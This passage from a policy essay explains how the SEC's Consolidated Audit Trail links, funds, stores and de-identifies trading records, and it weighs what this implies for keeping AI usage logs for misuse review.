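| Exchange | Carries it out | X09 | |

The CAT's software joins A17 to B52 through R1, and B52 to X09 through R2. It then gives the whole chain one number, so a regulator can follow Carla's order from start to finish.

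Because the sender and the receiver both report, it is hard for one firm to leave something out unnoticed. If Birch omitted Carla's order, Alder's record of sending it would still show the break in the chain. A reviewer of AI usage logs needs a second record like this to find missing entries. Double reporting doesn't help if Alder and Birch agree to hide the order, or if Alder never passes it on.

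To save money, some trading firms want the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. The SEC has asked whether reports from only one side would be less accurate. Even if they were just as accurate when every firm is honest, dropping the duplicates would remove a check on dishonest firms.

Late or faulty records also break chains, and the repairs take time. *Declawing The CAT* (2025), a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that the CAT used to produce provisional chains by 9 p.m. on the day after a trade. Since September 2025 it has had to produce only the final chains, by 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day, unless a regulator asks for the provisional ones. It adds late records to existing chains once a quarter. In March 2026 the SEC relaxed some processing deadlines again.

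That pace works for investigating last month's trading, but a reviewer trying to stop a cyberattack would need linked AI logs within minutes or hours.

Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may search the CAT, and only for regulatory work. The system logs their direct queries and bulk downloads, so someone can later check on the reviewers.

### Ten times the records and several times the cost

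The 2016 plan projected that the CAT would process about 58 billion records a day. In 2024, the CAT took in 154 trillion records, or about 611 billion per trading day. At an assumed 300 bytes per record, that is about 180 terabytes a day, roughly the amount of text Google's APIs were processing in October 2026. The volume of data therefore shouldn't prevent an outside body from holding AI usage logs.

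In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, or around a dollar per million records at 2024's volume. These budgets don't include what brokers spend on preparing their reports, and the SEC was still asking brokers for that figure in April 2026.

Part of the saving came from keeping less data. The SEC cut the CAT's storage requirement from the original six years to five in September 2025 and to three in March 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). Three years is still about 36 times as long as the 30 days that AI providers commonly keep conversations. The March changes also let exchanges stop reporting messages they had rejected. That may be sensible for a stock market, but an AI log should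 keep refused prompts because they can show what someone was trying to do.

The industry has argued for years over who should pay for the audit trail. Under an interim arrangement from March 2026, the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. The brokers' share ends after March 2028. A federal appeals court had thrown out the previous arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports.

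The voting rules made the costs harder to control. Each exchange has one vote, but a few companies own most of the exchanges, and two of these companies together can block a major decision. FINRA has one vote in 28, although it oversees brokers' trading outside exchanges, which accounts for over 40 per cent of the volume in US shares. FINRA also blames the SEC for some of the cost, because the SEC specified much of the design without having to pay for it. A law on AI logs could easily repeat this mistake if it let one body set the requirements and made another pay for them.

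### What the CAT has caught

FINRA uses the CAT to look for insider trading and for front running, in which someone who knows a large order is coming trades ahead of it. It also looks for spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to create a false impression of demand. The data also helps FINRA decide which firms to examine and reduces how much information it has to request from them.

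CNA mentions one specific case, in which the SEC cited CAT data in the prosecution of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. The log can therefore supply evidence, but CNA doesn't say whether the log data raised the first suspicion or whether the older records would have been enough.

The CAT will probably show more than those records did. Blue sheets don't show a false order that the trader cancelled, because it never became a trade. Someone who places false orders on one exchange and profits on another may also look innocent to each exchange, much as a user who splits an attack across several accounts may look innocent in each one.

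Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much more regulators detect with the CAT than they did with earlier records. FINRA writes that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation, but it gives no figure, and one of its subsidiaries runs the system under contract. The SEC's first question in its April review was whether regulators needed the CAT at all.

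Regulators could test what the fuller record adds by taking a year of the CAT records they already have, removing everything the older systems would have lacked, and running the same detection programs on both versions. The extra confirmed cases from the full version would show the gain, but not how much manipulation goes undetected in both. An AI provider could run a similar test by giving its detection programs metadata alone, then separate conversations, then conversations linked by account.

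### The dispute over names

The SEC's original plan required the CAT to collect customers' personal details, which would have put the identities and trading histories of American investors in one place. The SEC has since removed almost all of these details:

| Date | What the SEC let the CAT stop collecting |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security or taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
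| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of Americans |
| January 2026 | The same details of foreigners, and names and addresses of companies and authorised traders |

The January decision also allowed the CAT's operators to delete the customer details they had already collected.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, argues that the earlier collection violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order the CAT at all, and in February 2026 the court kept that case on hold until 15 July. The association won the funding case in 2025, and in March 2026 opponents went back to the appeals court to challenge the new arrangement.

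Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers because the CAT can generate a code for that customer. To learn the name, they have to ask a broker, and firms have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. An AI log could similarly use a stable code for each user, with the names held elsewhere. A reviewer could then connect a person's conversations without knowing who the person was, which might not be possible with logs de-identified like those in the New York copyright case.

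But requesting a name tells the broker that a regulator is interested in one of its customers, which is a problem if the broker is involved. AI providers would also find it harder to give each person a single code, because brokers have to establish who their customers are, while a chatbot user may be able to open 29 accounts with 29 email addresses.

Codes don't fully protect privacy either. Suppose an employee of an exchange knows that a fund bought 80,000 shares of a small company at 10:04 one morning. If he can search the CAT, he can find that purchase, read off the fund's code and look up its other trades. He might be caught afterwards through the query log, but only if someone reads it and doubts that he had a regulatory reason for the search. The same attack would work on AI conversations if users' names were replaced with codes.

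Removing names also made the CAT less useful to thieves. FINRA's chief executive had argued in January 2025 that the system should stop collecting retail investors' personal information, even though he considered its security controls extensive. The trading data is still valuable without names because it could reveal investment strategies. In its April review, the SEC asks whether the CAT needs stronger protection.

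### Who will hold it next

The exchanges and FINRA currently own the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) jointly. They are separate from the brokers they oversee, but most exchanges earn money from trading, and the log includes their own activity. The SEC is therefore a more independent reviewer, although it doesn't own the log.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data to the SEC or a contractor it chooses, and Congress would fund the system. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC would also replace the current thresholds for reporting errors with a duty to correct them, and require firms to review their written correction procedures every year. The exchanges and FINRA would keep their access. Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its funding through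 fees that exchanges tend to pass on.

Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The existing rules apply in the meantime. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

The proposal is notable because SEC chair Paul Atkins used to criticise the CAT. He had called it a step into "mass surveillance", according to Global Relay, and he contributed to Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called for abolishing the CAT. The exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). By then FINRA had retired its old system, so abolishing the CAT would have left regulators with less than they had in 2010.

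### How far the comparison goes

The CAT is good evidence that a law can make competing firms send a full record of their customers' activity to a shared database. That matters for AI because one person may misuse several providers' models, as in the Kenyan influence operation.

Trading is easier to log than AI use because brokers need access to the market and can lose their right to trade if they refuse to report. Carla can't buy shares on an exchange without a broker. The CAT misses trades made entirely outside the firms that have to report, but those trades are a poor substitute for access to the stock market. A local open-weight model, by contrast, may be good enough for many kinds of misuse.

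A trade also usually passes through several firms that must report it, while an ordinary chat involves only the user and the provider. An AI agent's activity is more like a trade, because the websites the agent visits can keep their own records. If the websites agreed to share those records, a reviewer could match them with the agent's tool calls.

The stock market differs most from AI in how investigators read the records. To look for spoofing, a program can search for large buy orders that a trader cancelled soon after selling the same share. Many innocent traders cancel orders too, so investigators still have to show that the trader never meant to buy. But the suspicious pattern consists of times, prices and quantities, and the law defines what investigators have to prove.

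Even the first search is difficult with a conversation, because a thief and a bank's security team may type the same request. There is also no agreed legal list of "AI misuse" to search for. Each provider writes its own rules, and some things they prohibit, such as sexually explicit fiction, may be legal.

Conversations with an AI can reveal far more about someone than a list of share orders, which can show how rich they are and what they expect to happen to a company. A government that held everyone's conversations could use them against its critics. The SEC's proposal to hold the CAT itself is therefore a poor model for AI logs, unless officials would need the agreement of a court or another independent body to read the conversations.
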